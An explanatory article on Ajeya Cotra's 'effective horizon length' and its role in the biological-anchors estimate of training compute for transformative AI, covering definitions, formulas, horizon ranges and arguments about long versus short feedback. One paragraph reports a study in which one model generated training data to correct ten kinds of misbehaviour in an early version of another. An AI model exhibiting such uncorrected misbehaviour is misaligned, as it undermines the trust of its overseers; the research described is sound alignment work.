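# Effective horizon length and the data cost of training transformative AI models

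## What effective horizon length means

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience a machine learning model must process before its trainers can tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the economy comparable to that of the industrial revolution, which Cotra took to be roughly tenfold faster growth. She used the human brain as a yardstick for the computation needed to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. The forecast is usually called "biological anchors" because of this comparison with the brain. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten to twenty years because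 the answer would affect what it funded.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra ranked effective horizon length as the second most important input to the forecast, after the estimate of the brain's computing power. The values under consideration run from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and the estimated cost of training rises in proportion. According to figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That growth affects how much training developers can afford, while horizon length affects how much training a model needs.

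### How models learn

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, some more than a trillion. To train one, a developer runs it on an example, computes a loss (a number that measures how bad the output was) and works out for every parameter whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The list of those slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step downhill,

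θ ← θ − η∇L,

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. The slope from a single example is a noisy guide, so developers average over a batch of examples before each step. The unit of cost is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips do in bulk.

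Language models learn mostly from text, which software first splits into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is large when it gave the actual next token a low probability. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding the strengths and weaknesses of these systems requires considering the task they are trained on, next-word prediction over internet text. The relevant feature of this task for horizon length is that the model gets feedback at every token.

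In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model acts, its surroundings respond, and eventually it receives a reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start to the final reward. An outcome reward is given once, at the end, for success or failure, while process rewards are given for intermediate steps. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions earned a reward. Many algorithms also discount future rewards, counting a reward t steps away at only γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so with γ = 0.99 the algorithm in effect looks about 100 steps ahead.

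Cotra counted experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of experience that would take a human one second, however fast the machine runs. In Cotra's illustration, which Epoch AI repeats in its visual summary of the forecast, people read about three or four words of ordinary prose per second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that processes 4,000 words in one second of real time has had at least a thousand subjective seconds of experience.

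### The definition

Effective horizon length, usually written H, is "how much data the model must process (on average) to tell", at a given level of confidence, whether a perturbation to the model improves or worsens its performance. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes this wording. H is measured in subjective seconds.

Suppose someone slightly changes a few of a model's parameters. The time it takes to tell whether the changed model is better than the original depends on the task. If the task is predicting words, both models get a score several times per subjective second, but the scores differ so little that it takes many words to detect the gap. If the task is balancing a pole on a fingertip, the effect of a clumsy correction is visible within about a second. If the task is running a company, the effect of a slightly worse strategy may show up in the accounts a year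 later, mixed in with the effects of everything else that happened that year.

A standard piece of statistics makes the comparison exact. Suppose each attempt at the task takes T subjective seconds and yields one score, the scores vary from attempt to attempt with variance σ², and the two models differ in average score by δ. To see that difference at z standard errors, each model needs about 2z²σ²/δ² independent attempts, and so about

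2z² · (σ²/δ²) · T

subjective seconds of experience. Let one model succeed 50% of the time and the other 51%, and ask for two standard errors. The formula gives 20,000 attempts each. At one second per attempt, that is five and a half hours of experience. At one year per attempt, it is 20,000 years.

The answer in this example depends on how small the perturbation is and how much confidence one wants, and Cotra's definition specifies neither. A value of H therefore means little on its own, but the ratio of H between two tasks is informative. The forecast in effect sets the scale by placing language modelling at around one subjective second, and it estimates the number of data points a model needs from the records of language models that developers had already trained.

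### What makes a horizon long

Cotra listed several things that can lengthen H, and the formula shows how each does so. One is sparse feedback. A model playing the strategy video game StarCraft may act for ten minutes and learn only at the end whether it won, so T is ten minutes however many decisions it made. In a smaller example from Epoch AI, a model reads a sentence and answers a true-or-false question, so the effective horizon might be the length of the sentence.

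A closely related factor is how long an action takes to have its consequences. In the interview, Cotra described a five-step errand in which someone walks to the kitchen, puts on a pot of coffee, waits for it to boil and pours it. The feedback at the end is perfectly reliable, but it comes only once the coffee is in the cup. Sparse feedback doesn't always mean slow consequences, though. Winning at StarCraft is a sparse signal, but the effect of one bad move may be visible within seconds, and somebody could in principle reward the model for avoiding it.

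A proxy is a measure that stands in for the result that matters and comes sooner. For example, a company's monthly sales are a proxy for whether the company will thrive. Proxies can be noisy, which raises σ², or biased. Bias is worse because more data will average out noise, but more data from a biased proxy only makes the trainer surer of the wrong answer. At some point the trainer has to go back to the slow signal to check for bias. Chance in the world acts much like noise in the proxy, since a bad year can follow a sound decision.

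Rare but important inputs can also lengthen the effective horizon. Suppose a change to a driving model matters only when a child runs into the road, which happens once in a thousand hours. Each useful comparison of the model with and without the change then requires a thousand hours of driving, even though the event itself provides feedback within a second.

A short task can therefore have a long effective horizon. Consider a one-second task where the model succeeds about half the time and the grader gives the right verdict only 55% of the time. The visible difference between the two models shrinks to a tenth of the true one, and because δ is squared in the formula, the number of attempts needed rises a hundredfold. The task now needs as much experience as a reliably graded task that lasts a hundred seconds. If the grader is right 50.5% of the time, the factor is 10,000, and the one-second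 task has the same effective horizon as a reliably graded task that lasts nearly three hours.

Cotra's account is not entirely consistent. The written definition counts noise among the sources of horizon length, but when Filan suggested that the concept sounded like the variability of the gradient, Cotra answered that the two were related but distinct. Cotra's example was a version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which the trainer gives feedback on only 50%, 10% or 1% of the model's guesses. The model must then see far more images to get the same signal, but it can process them in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. The steps of the coffee errand can't be done in parallel, since each depends on the previous one.

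Filan asked why this should matter if the aim was only to count computation, since a hundred images require the same computation whether the model sees them together or in a row. Cotra replied that the forecast extrapolates its data requirements from existing training runs. Cotra was willing to assume that those runs already contain a typical amount of noise, but not a typical amount of delay, because delay appeared to be growing. The discount rates in Atari experiments around 2015 implied that the model was optimizing for the next seven seconds, while those for Dota and StarCraft around 2020 implied five to ten minutes. H therefore mostly represents delay in the forecast, although its definition is broader.

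### Seconds, samples or bits?

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's post sharing the draft, complained that H seemed to change its units. "How much data" suggests an amount of information, but Cotra then gives H in subjective seconds, and the formula for training compute works only if H is in subjective seconds *per sample*. The commenter supposed that one could convert data to seconds by measuring how long a brain needs to process the data, but called this an implicit leap of faith. Cotra did not reply to the comment in that thread.

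Most of the difficulty can be resolved. Reading speed lets us convert text into time, so for a language model "three or four words" and "one subjective second" are the same quantity. AI researcher Rohin Shah explains in a summary earlier in the thread that the forecast counts each stretch of experience one effective horizon long as a single data point. Total experience is therefore the number of data points times the seconds in each. The formula needs the words "per sample" because it adds up many data points, while the definition describes only one.

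The objection still applies to the rate used to convert data into subjective seconds. Prose, speech and video games have a natural rate because there is a human pace to compare with. Raw protein sequences have no such pace, so the forecaster has to pick a rate arbitrarily, and that choice can change H by a large factor even though the task stays the same.

### What the doubling assumption claims

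The same commenter also asked why the horizon is defined through perturbations. Cotra wanted to use it to predict how much data training would need, and expected that, other things equal, training would take twice as much data if it took twice as much experience to tell whether a change helped.

If effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change improves the model, then the total experience needed for training is proportional to it almost by definition. Suppose that getting from random parameters to a competent model takes N small improvements, and that each takes H subjective seconds to identify. The total is N × H, so doubling H doubles it. Gradient descent estimates the slopes for all the parameters together rather than trying one change at a time, but every step still needs enough experience for the average slope to point in a useful direction.

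Another commenter, Vaniver, asked where the linear relation came from. Vaniver thought H looked like the optimal batch size (the number of examples worth averaging before each step), which has a more complicated relation to total data. Cotra agreed that the shape of the relation was seriously uncertain, and thought this was implicitly a reason to give more weight both to short horizons and to the possibility that every estimate in the forecast was too low. Cotra still predicted linear scaling in clean artificial cases. For example, Cotra expected that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game would double the computation needed for training.

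It very likely would. But the blank frames don't change the game's difficulty, the number of things to learn, or the clues about each, so N is fixed by construction. A real task that takes twice as long may require more or fewer skills, and may provide more intermediate clues.

The empirical claim, which could be wrong, is that a forecaster can infer H from how long a task takes. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* starts from the intuition that, because balancing a pole has a feedback loop of under a second and running a company has one of months or years, the second horizon should be up to eight orders of magnitude longer. But its author says in the discussion below the post that a person learning to run a company probably gets much of the relevant feedback far sooner. A failed sales pitch is apparent within the hour, and a bad hire is often obvious within weeks. Nobody knows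 how to split a long task into such pieces or how much weight to give each, and the author expects naive estimates based on duration to be too high.

The alternative is to measure H by experiment, training models of many sizes on the task and fitting a curve, which the author thought only a handful of organisations could do accurately. The result would still depend on how the trainer set up the rewards. Cotra made this point about the coffee errand, which becomes easier to learn if each step in the right direction is rewarded, though it takes just as long to do. So H describes a task together with its source of feedback. A year-long project with trustworthy weekly feedback could have an effective horizon of about a week, while the one-second task with the nearly random grader has an effective horizon of hours.

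### Four things called a horizon

Some of the confusion in this subject arises because writers use "horizon" or "horizon length" for at least four quantities, and often support an argument about one with evidence about another.

| Quantity | What it is | Usual unit | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon length | Experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model helps | Subjective seconds | The model, the task and the feedback together |
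| Discount horizon | Future steps over which a reinforcement learning algorithm counts rewards, about 1/(1−γ) | Steps | The trainer's choice of γ |
| Episode length | Duration of one complete attempt | Tokens, steps or subjective seconds | The task and how the model goes about it |
| Measured time horizon | Length of task an AI agent completes at a stated success rate | Skilled-human working time | The trained agent's results on a set of tests |

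The discount horizon is the easiest to mistake for H, because forecasters have used it as a stand-in. Shah's summary gives the effective horizon as the smaller of the actual horizon and 1/(1−γ), and Cotra's figures for Atari and Dota are also discount horizons. But researchers choose γ, and Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) speculate in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that it puts only an upper limit on the task's horizon. In their view, the length that matters is the delay between the actions the agent is currently learning and the reward. That delay may grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to ones with slower feedback.

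Measured time horizon describes what a finished agent can do, whereas H describes what it takes to train one. The evaluation group METR popularised the measure, and the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* calls it "horizon length", which makes the two easy to confuse. Testers record how long skilled professionals take over each task, and an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds at a chosen rate, such as half the time, on tasks that take those professionals four hours. METR (2026) cautions that the measure describes how much uninterrupted human labour the agent can replace, not how long it can work alone. The AI Futures Project uses Cotra's definition to explain why agents have struggled with long tasks, but adds in a footnote that its own sense of "horizon" is somewhat different and owes more to the work of AI researcher Richard Ngo.

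One example can show all four. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to fix a software fault that would take a professional four hours. The agent reads and writes 40,000 tokens, or about 30,000 words, before it submits its fix, so the episode lasts between two and three subjective hours at human reading speed. If the developer sets γ to 1, the algorithm does not discount future rewards, and only the end of the episode limits the discount horizon. The agent's measured time horizon is four hours only if it succeeds at the stated rate on tasks that take a professional that long. The effective horizon could be many episodes long if the only feedback is an unreliable pass or fail at the end, or a few minutes if the agent runs a good set of tests after every edit and the developer rewards it for each test passed.

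## How horizon length enters the compute estimate

Whether that coding agent's effective horizon is a few minutes or many hours changes its estimated training cost by the same factor, because H is one of the terms that the 2020 forecast multiplies together. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wrote the cost of training a transformative model as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

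F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, and H is the number of subjective seconds in one data point. K·P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs, where the constants K and α describe how data requirements grow with model size.

The product F × H is therefore the compute needed for a single data point, and the estimate depends largely on what counts as one. In the interview with Filan, Cotra gave some examples. A data point could be one word that a language model predicts. It could be an hour spent on a hard mathematics problem, after which the model checks the answer in the back of the book. At the longest, it could be an animal's whole life, after which the only feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

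One simplification in the product is that it leaves out the computation needed to run the training environment. The forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* is about this omission, and its discussion quotes a passage in which Cotra argued that the environment needs almost no computation when the model works on text, code or images. For video games, she argued that the game engine and the agent playing the game use roughly similar amounts. She was less sure about rich simulated worlds with detailed physics or other creatures, but still thought the model would probably account for most of the computation.

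The other simplification pushes the estimate up. Multiplying F by H counts the compute for running the model through the entire horizon, but some tasks only need the model at the start. For example, an agent might make an investment decision in an hour, and the trainer then simulates a year to see how it turns out. Cotra lists this among the reasons the true horizon might be shorter than it looks, since simulating the year should take much less compute than running a brain-sized model for the whole year.

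### The values Cotra used

F starts from the human brain, whose computing power Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra summarized the argument in the interview with Filan: each synapse (a connection between neurons) performs roughly one to ten operations when it fires, synapses fire about once a second, and computation inside neurons doesn't dominate the total because there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses.

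Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, which puts F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Human designs tend to be worse than evolution's by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), as cameras are worse than eyes. But a transformative model needn't do everything a brain does, which she thought might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude.

Cotra derived the parameter count, P, from F, the model's FLOP per second. In typical neural networks, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations each time the network runs from input to output. Cotra expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 such runs per second, because people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra simplified this by dividing F by about 30, which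 gives a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

For the data requirement, Cotra drew on learning theory and on records of existing models, and ended up with α of about 0.8 and K of about 1,700. An α of 1 would mean that data grows in proportion to parameters. At 0.8 it grows a little more slowly, so that doubling the size of the model multiplies the data by about 1.7. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters,

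K·P^α = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points,

or about two per parameter. Multiplying by F gives about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of H.

In this set-up, training compute grows as F^1.8, because a larger F means more computation per second and also more parameters, which require more data. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is too low by a factor of ten, the estimate of training compute is too low by a factor of about 63. The same error in H changes it only tenfold. This supports Cotra's decision to rank the brain estimate above horizon length in importance, even though she was more uncertain about H.

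### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra divided the possible values of H into three ranges, "somewhat arbitrarily" by her own account. Each range covers a factor of a thousand. The bottom of the short range is close to the shortest horizons of problems developers were already solving in 2020. The top of the long range, a billion seconds, is longer than a person in the ancestral environment would have taken to grow up and reproduce.

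Within each range, Cotra used a log-uniform distribution, which makes every tenfold step equally likely. In the short range, 1 to 1,000 seconds, a value between 1 and 10 seconds is as probable as one between 100 and 1,000. The median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, so the short range's median is √(1 × 1,000), or about 32 seconds.

| Range | H | Median H | Cost from central values | Published median cost |
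|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The fourth column is 6.5 × 10³⁰ multiplied by the median H in seconds. Its values differ from the published medians because Cotra combined full probability distributions for F, P, K and α, rather than just their medians. The median of a combined distribution can differ from the value calculated from the individual medians, especially when one of the uncertain quantities is an exponent.

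The spacing between the published medians is harder to explain. Each horizon-length range is a thousand times longer than the one before but otherwise identical, so if nothing else changes, the compute estimate must also rise a thousandfold at each step, whether it is calculated from midpoints or distributions. The published medians rise by more than three thousand each time. Epoch AI's summary of the forecast gives slightly different medians of 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, which rise by only about three hundred. Both sets are consistent with unrounded medians near 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷, with the outer two rounded in opposite directions. Horizon length therefore probably accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the published short and long estimates, and rounding for the other.

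Cotra's draft also misprints the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which is the median of the medium range. A log-uniform distribution from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about 65 days and span four and a half orders of magnitude, but Cotra gives a median of one year and says that all three ranges span three orders of magnitude. The median and width she gives both imply a lower end of 1,000,000 seconds, which is the figure in Epoch AI's summary.

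At F = 10¹⁶, a data point lasting 32 seconds takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so that data point would cost about three dollars. A data point lasting a year takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about three million dollars' worth of compute, and the model would need hundreds of trillions of them. Each would take more compute than DeepMind used for the entire training run of AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, which at about 10²³ FLOP was the most compute-intensive run of 2019.

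A long horizon requires more calendar time as well as more computation, because the steps within a data point have to happen in order. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that a model which needs 100 million data points can often process them in batches of 100,000 and so finish in 1,000 updates. If every data point lasts a subjective year, those updates take 1,000 subjective years, and the model would have to run a thousand times faster than a person to finish in one calendar year. Cotra was fairly confident that training time would be manageable for short and medium horizons, but quite unsure about the longest ones.

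### A worked example: learning a new video game

Cotra tested the formula on a smaller problem than training a transformative model. By 2020, nobody had convincingly trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. This requires meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own, faster way of learning new skills. Cotra thought meta-learning was the most likely reason a transformative task would need a long horizon, and she wanted to know whether cost could explain meta-learning's limited success.

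People take several hours to get good at a new game, so Cotra set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the size of the model she looked at animals. Mice can learn complex behaviours, while the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous, so she assumed a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with F of 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. The formula then gives

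3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Cotra concluded that it was no surprise that nobody had done it, since a model that learns video games quickly isn't worth anything like that much.

The draft's printed formula for this calculation has 10¹¹ inside the power where the parameter count should be. Using that number gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly $4 billion. Cotra's answer follows from 3 × 10⁹ parameters, so the error is in the printed formula and not in her result.

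The example also shows the effect of H alone. If the same model could learn from the same number of data points with feedback every second instead of every hour, the cost would fall by a factor of 3,600, to about $65,000. The explanation of the missing result therefore depends on the assumption that learning to learn a game needs tens of billions of hour-long data points. Cotra offered it as plausible but had no experiment that varied the horizon to test it.

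### When a task mixes horizons

So far every data point has had the same length, but real tasks involve skills that play out over different timescales. A StarCraft player uses reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model has to get the grammar of each phrase right and keep a character's name the same throughout a novel. When lengths vary, H in the formula is the average length of a data point. Since the lengths can differ by factors of millions, a few long data points can dominate the average.

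Cotra gives an artificial example of a simulated robot with a complicated body. Learning to move at all is hard, but feedback is immediate. Once the robot can move, it gets a reward only if it keeps going left for 10,000 steps. If learning to move takes N data points of one step each, and learning to go left takes M data points of 10,000 steps each, the effective horizon of the whole problem is roughly

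(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

"Keep going left" is a simple rule, so M may be tiny. With a million short data points and ten long ones, the average horizon is 1.1 steps. With a hundred long ones it is 2, and with ten thousand it is about 100, even though 99% of the data is short.

Cotra saw a possible real example in OpenAI's system for the battle game Dota. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy, so it may have needed few long examples. Cotra was cautious about this explanation because it's very difficult to tell what fraction of a network's capacity goes to which skill, or whether the question makes sense.

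Cotra had heard three views on what the average would be for a transformative model. On one view, nearly all the difficulty lies in learning to predict what comes next, as language models do. This training gives constant feedback and builds concepts that the model can reuse, so it would need only a little extra training to learn long-horizon skills. The effective horizon would then stay close to that of language modelling.

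The opposing view is that some minimum share of the data has to be long. Suppose that 1% of the data points last a subjective year and the rest last one second. The average is then

0.01 × 31.6 million + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 316,000 seconds,

or about three and a half days. The 99% of short data contributes less than one second to that figure. At the central values the training cost is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, ten thousand times the cost for a 32-second horizon. For the year-long data to contribute no more than the short data, it would have to make up only about one data point in 30 million. Cotra points out that spreading the data evenly over the orders of magnitude leads to the same place. With a tenth of the data at each length from 1 second, 10 seconds and so on up to a billion seconds, the average comes to about three and a half years.

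The third view is a compromise, in which skills learned over short timescales partly carry over to longer ones. Cotra models it as a decay. A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, one second. A share q of what remains goes to ten-second horizons, a share q of what then remains goes to hundred-second horizons, and so on. The last step, a billion seconds, takes everything left over. Written out, the effective horizon is

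H = q + q(1−q) × 10 + q(1−q)² × 10² + … + q(1−q)⁸ × 10⁸ + (1−q)⁹ × 10⁹ seconds.

With q = 0.2, the leftover share is 0.8⁹, or about 13% of the data. These data points contribute 134 million seconds and the rest add about 4 million, for a total of 138 million seconds, or about 4.4 years. With q = 0.8, the leftover share is 0.2⁹, or about one data point in two million. It contributes 512 seconds and the rest add 409, for a total of 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

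The effective horizon is 25 days at q = 0.5 and nine seconds at q = 0.9, although both values of q might sound reasonable to someone who believes in partial transfer. The estimate is this sensitive because each step up makes the data points ten times longer but multiplies their number by 1−q. When q is below 0.9, length grows faster than the number shrinks, so the longest horizons contribute the most to the average. Even at q = 0.8, where only one data point in two million has the longest horizon, those points account for more than half of the average.

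Cotra also considered using the human genome to estimate how much long-horizon data a model needs. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of synapses in the brain, which might be a hint that there is relatively little to learn over horizons of years. Putting 750 million parameters into K·P^α gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, or one in 30,000 of those a brain-sized network needs. If each of these lasts five years, they add about an hour and a half to the average length of a data point. The effective horizon can therefore be in the medium range even if some data points last several years.

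Cotra gave this idea some weight but had a reason to doubt it. Mice have genomes about the same size as ours, so by the same reasoning the video-game model should have cost less than $3 million to train, and somebody would probably have managed it by 2020. When she began the project, she leaned towards thinking that long-horizon data would dominate. By the end she was "ultimately very uncertain", and she thought that differing intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

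### Why H separates the three estimates

F, P, K and α have the same distributions in the short, medium and long estimates. All four are uncertain, some of them very uncertain, but an error in any of them moves the three estimates up or down together. Only H differs, and it is a multiplier, so the estimates differ by the same factors as the horizons.

H isn't the only large uncertainty in the forecast. Cotra said in the interview with Filan that the model's estimate of training compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude across all its hypotheses, whereas H spans nine. The estimate is also very sensitive to the exponent α. A commenter on Epoch's post about horizon length estimated by mental arithmetic that moving the exponent from 0.3 to 1.6 could raise the data requirement from about 10⁷ to 10²⁴. The author called the argument reasonable but still put more than 50% on an exponent of 1, and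 was more concerned with the multiplier for horizon length, which would remain even if the exponent were known.

Cotra gave the short range a probability of 20%, the medium range 30% and the long range 15%, with the remaining 35% on other hypotheses. Epoch AI's summary instead gives 15% for the short range and 20% for the long. According to Astral Codex Ten, the choice among the ranges hardly affected the forecast's central date because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so using only the estimate with a horizon of hours to days would barely change it.

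This is true of the average, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has a reason to prefer one range. The median horizons of the short and long ranges differ by a factor of a million. Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's forecast a 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, which would take about 11 years to make up that factor. It also reports 10.7-fold annual growth from more recent data, which would take about six.

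## What feedback horizon science and AI research require

Any reason to prefer one range of horizons has to come from the work a transformative model would do. Cotra treated months or years as the natural starting assumption, based on an argument about how animals became good at learning. She then gave six reasons why developers might manage with shorter horizons.

### Cotra's argument from evolution

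The argument has four steps:

1. A transformative model needs to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as people do.
2. Gradient descent learns much less efficiently than people do, and nobody seems likely to fix this soon.
3. Developers will therefore have to rely on meta-learning to give the model a more efficient way of learning.
4. Evolution gave animals this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. It may therefore take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

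Cotra borrowed only the length of a generation from evolution. Her forecast includes a separate hypothesis that training might take as much computation as evolution did, and she gave it much less weight.

A transformative model would need to learn efficiently because it would have to change the economy quickly. A model trained in 2020 would have had to double the economy by about 2024. Cotra thought a single model could do this either by taking over a wide range of jobs almost at once, or by speeding up research on some other powerful technology much more than tenfold. Both would involve a lot that wasn't in the training data. She didn't think all valuable work required such efficient learning, and expected that models trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of it. In a customer service call, for example, a good reply often depends only on what the customer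 has just said, so H would be shorter than the call.

A model may not need to match human learning to do research. A model that has read most of the literature in a field has less to learn than a new graduate student, and thousands of copies can share what each one learns. But research produces results that nobody has seen before, so a model doing research on its own has to learn something as it goes.

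The evidence that gradient descent is inefficient was strong in 2020. Professional players of StarCraft and Dota train for a few years, whereas AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's system played 7,000 of Dota. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. It was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

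However, these models started from random parameters, while people start with a brain that evolution has shaped. Gradient descent can be much quicker when a model already knows a lot. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the fully trained version Anthropic released. Published recipes for this kind of training use a hundred to a thousand times as many examples. The early version had already received some relevant training, and the comparison covers only those ten failures. Still, the inefficiency Cotra described seems to apply much more to building knowledge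 from nothing than to redirecting a model that already has it.

The step from generations to H is the weakest. Natural selection takes a generation to provide feedback because it works only through reproduction, but a developer can measure learning directly. To find out which of two models is better at learning an unfamiliar card game, the developer can give each an hour with it and see which plays better.

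Reproduction is also a noisy signal of learning ability, since a quick learner can die of an infection and a slow one can have ten offspring. Suppose that slightly better learning raises an animal's chance of reproducing from 50% to 51%. By the same calculation as for two models with those success rates, seeing the difference clearly would take about 20,000 lives of each kind. So on the full definition of H, evolution's horizon was thousands of lifetimes, and Cotra's single generation counts only the delay. A developer who tests learning directly can avoid most of the delay and noise.

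Some learning does take months, though. Cotra mentioned dogs, which people train over months to guide the blind or herd sheep, and a new scientist needs years to learn a field. If learning over months is a different ability from learning over an hour, developers may have to train it with data points that last months. Cotra imagined populations of agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result. But people can plan for outcomes much more than a generation away, which gave her some reason to expect transfer from shorter horizons.

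### Learning to learn from next-word prediction

Language models already do a kind of meta-learning called in-context learning. A model picks up a new pattern or skill from its input text while its parameters stay fixed. It can acquire this ability from ordinary next-token prediction training.

Suppose a manual defines an unfamiliar term on its first page and uses it on its tenth. A model that has understood the definition will give higher probabilities to the words that appear on page ten. The loss on those words therefore measures how well the model learned from page one, and the gradient traces the error back to how the model processed that page. Every later token provides another measurement, so researchers can find out whether a change to the parameters made the model a better learner without waiting for the end of the manual, let alone the end of a lifetime.

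This means that meta-learning doesn't have to involve long horizons, at least when the learning fits within the text a model can process at once. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens, which a person would read in about seven minutes. Cotra knew about GPT-3's in-context learning but didn't think it had shown much yet. A person could do most of the tasks in under a minute from the description alone, so they didn't require learning anything new, as her example of an unfamiliar video game would.

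Models can now learn such games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% in September 2026, using software that preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next. When it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. In one run with the preserved reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public, and the median covers only those who finished the level.

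These games are easier than the ones in Cotra's example, for which she assumed a horizon of an hour. They have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and people attempted about nine in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes each. It's also unclear how much of Astra's skill came from next-token prediction and how much from reinforcement learning on similar problems. Either way, developers have trained a model to learn new things in minutes, with fewer actions than people need, and it is very unlikely that they used data points lasting months. The only part of the evolutionary argument left is the claim that a model needs training on data points that last months if it is to learn over months.

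### The case for mostly short horizons

Rohin Shah defended the opposing view in an online discussion of Cotra's forecast. He argued that most of the training would be pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. Developers would then fine-tune the model on the long-horizon task, training it further on a smaller amount of data, which would take negligible computation. Shah recalled that this was an important reason for the weight he gave to short horizons.

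A "negligible" amount of long-horizon training could still include tens of thousands of episodes. At the central values in the forecast, a brain-sized model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, which at one second each is about 20 million years of experience. Adding 20,000 year-long episodes would increase the total by only 0.1%, and two million would increase it by 10%. The argument therefore requires that a model can learn long-horizon work from millions of examples at most, whereas the forecast's long-horizon estimate is based on hundreds of trillions.

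The other participant in the discussion was impressed by how much GPT-3 learned despite its "very short horizon length". Shah replied that horizon length is a property of the task, not the model. GPT-3 could take on tasks of up to 2,048 tokens, and its training text contained roughly 150 million stretches of that length. Shah thought it made sense within Cotra's framework that GPT-3 could do some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens.

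Cotra's formula gives about 1.7 trillion data points for a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. If each data point has to be 2,048 tokens long, GPT-3 was trained on about one ten-thousandth of that number. Either it did tasks that take minutes mainly with skills it had learned from feedback on single words, or the formula greatly overstates the data needed. Both explanations favour the case for short horizons, but only for tasks of that length.

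There are reasons to expect similar transfer to longer tasks. Text contains a lot of compressed experience. Reading that a company spent three years on a product nobody bought takes about two seconds, and a model that reads thousands of such accounts gets some information about which three-year plans fail. Cotra gave the example of a model trained on sums of many sizes, which might do best by discovering the actual rules of addition. Those rules would then work for numbers of any length.

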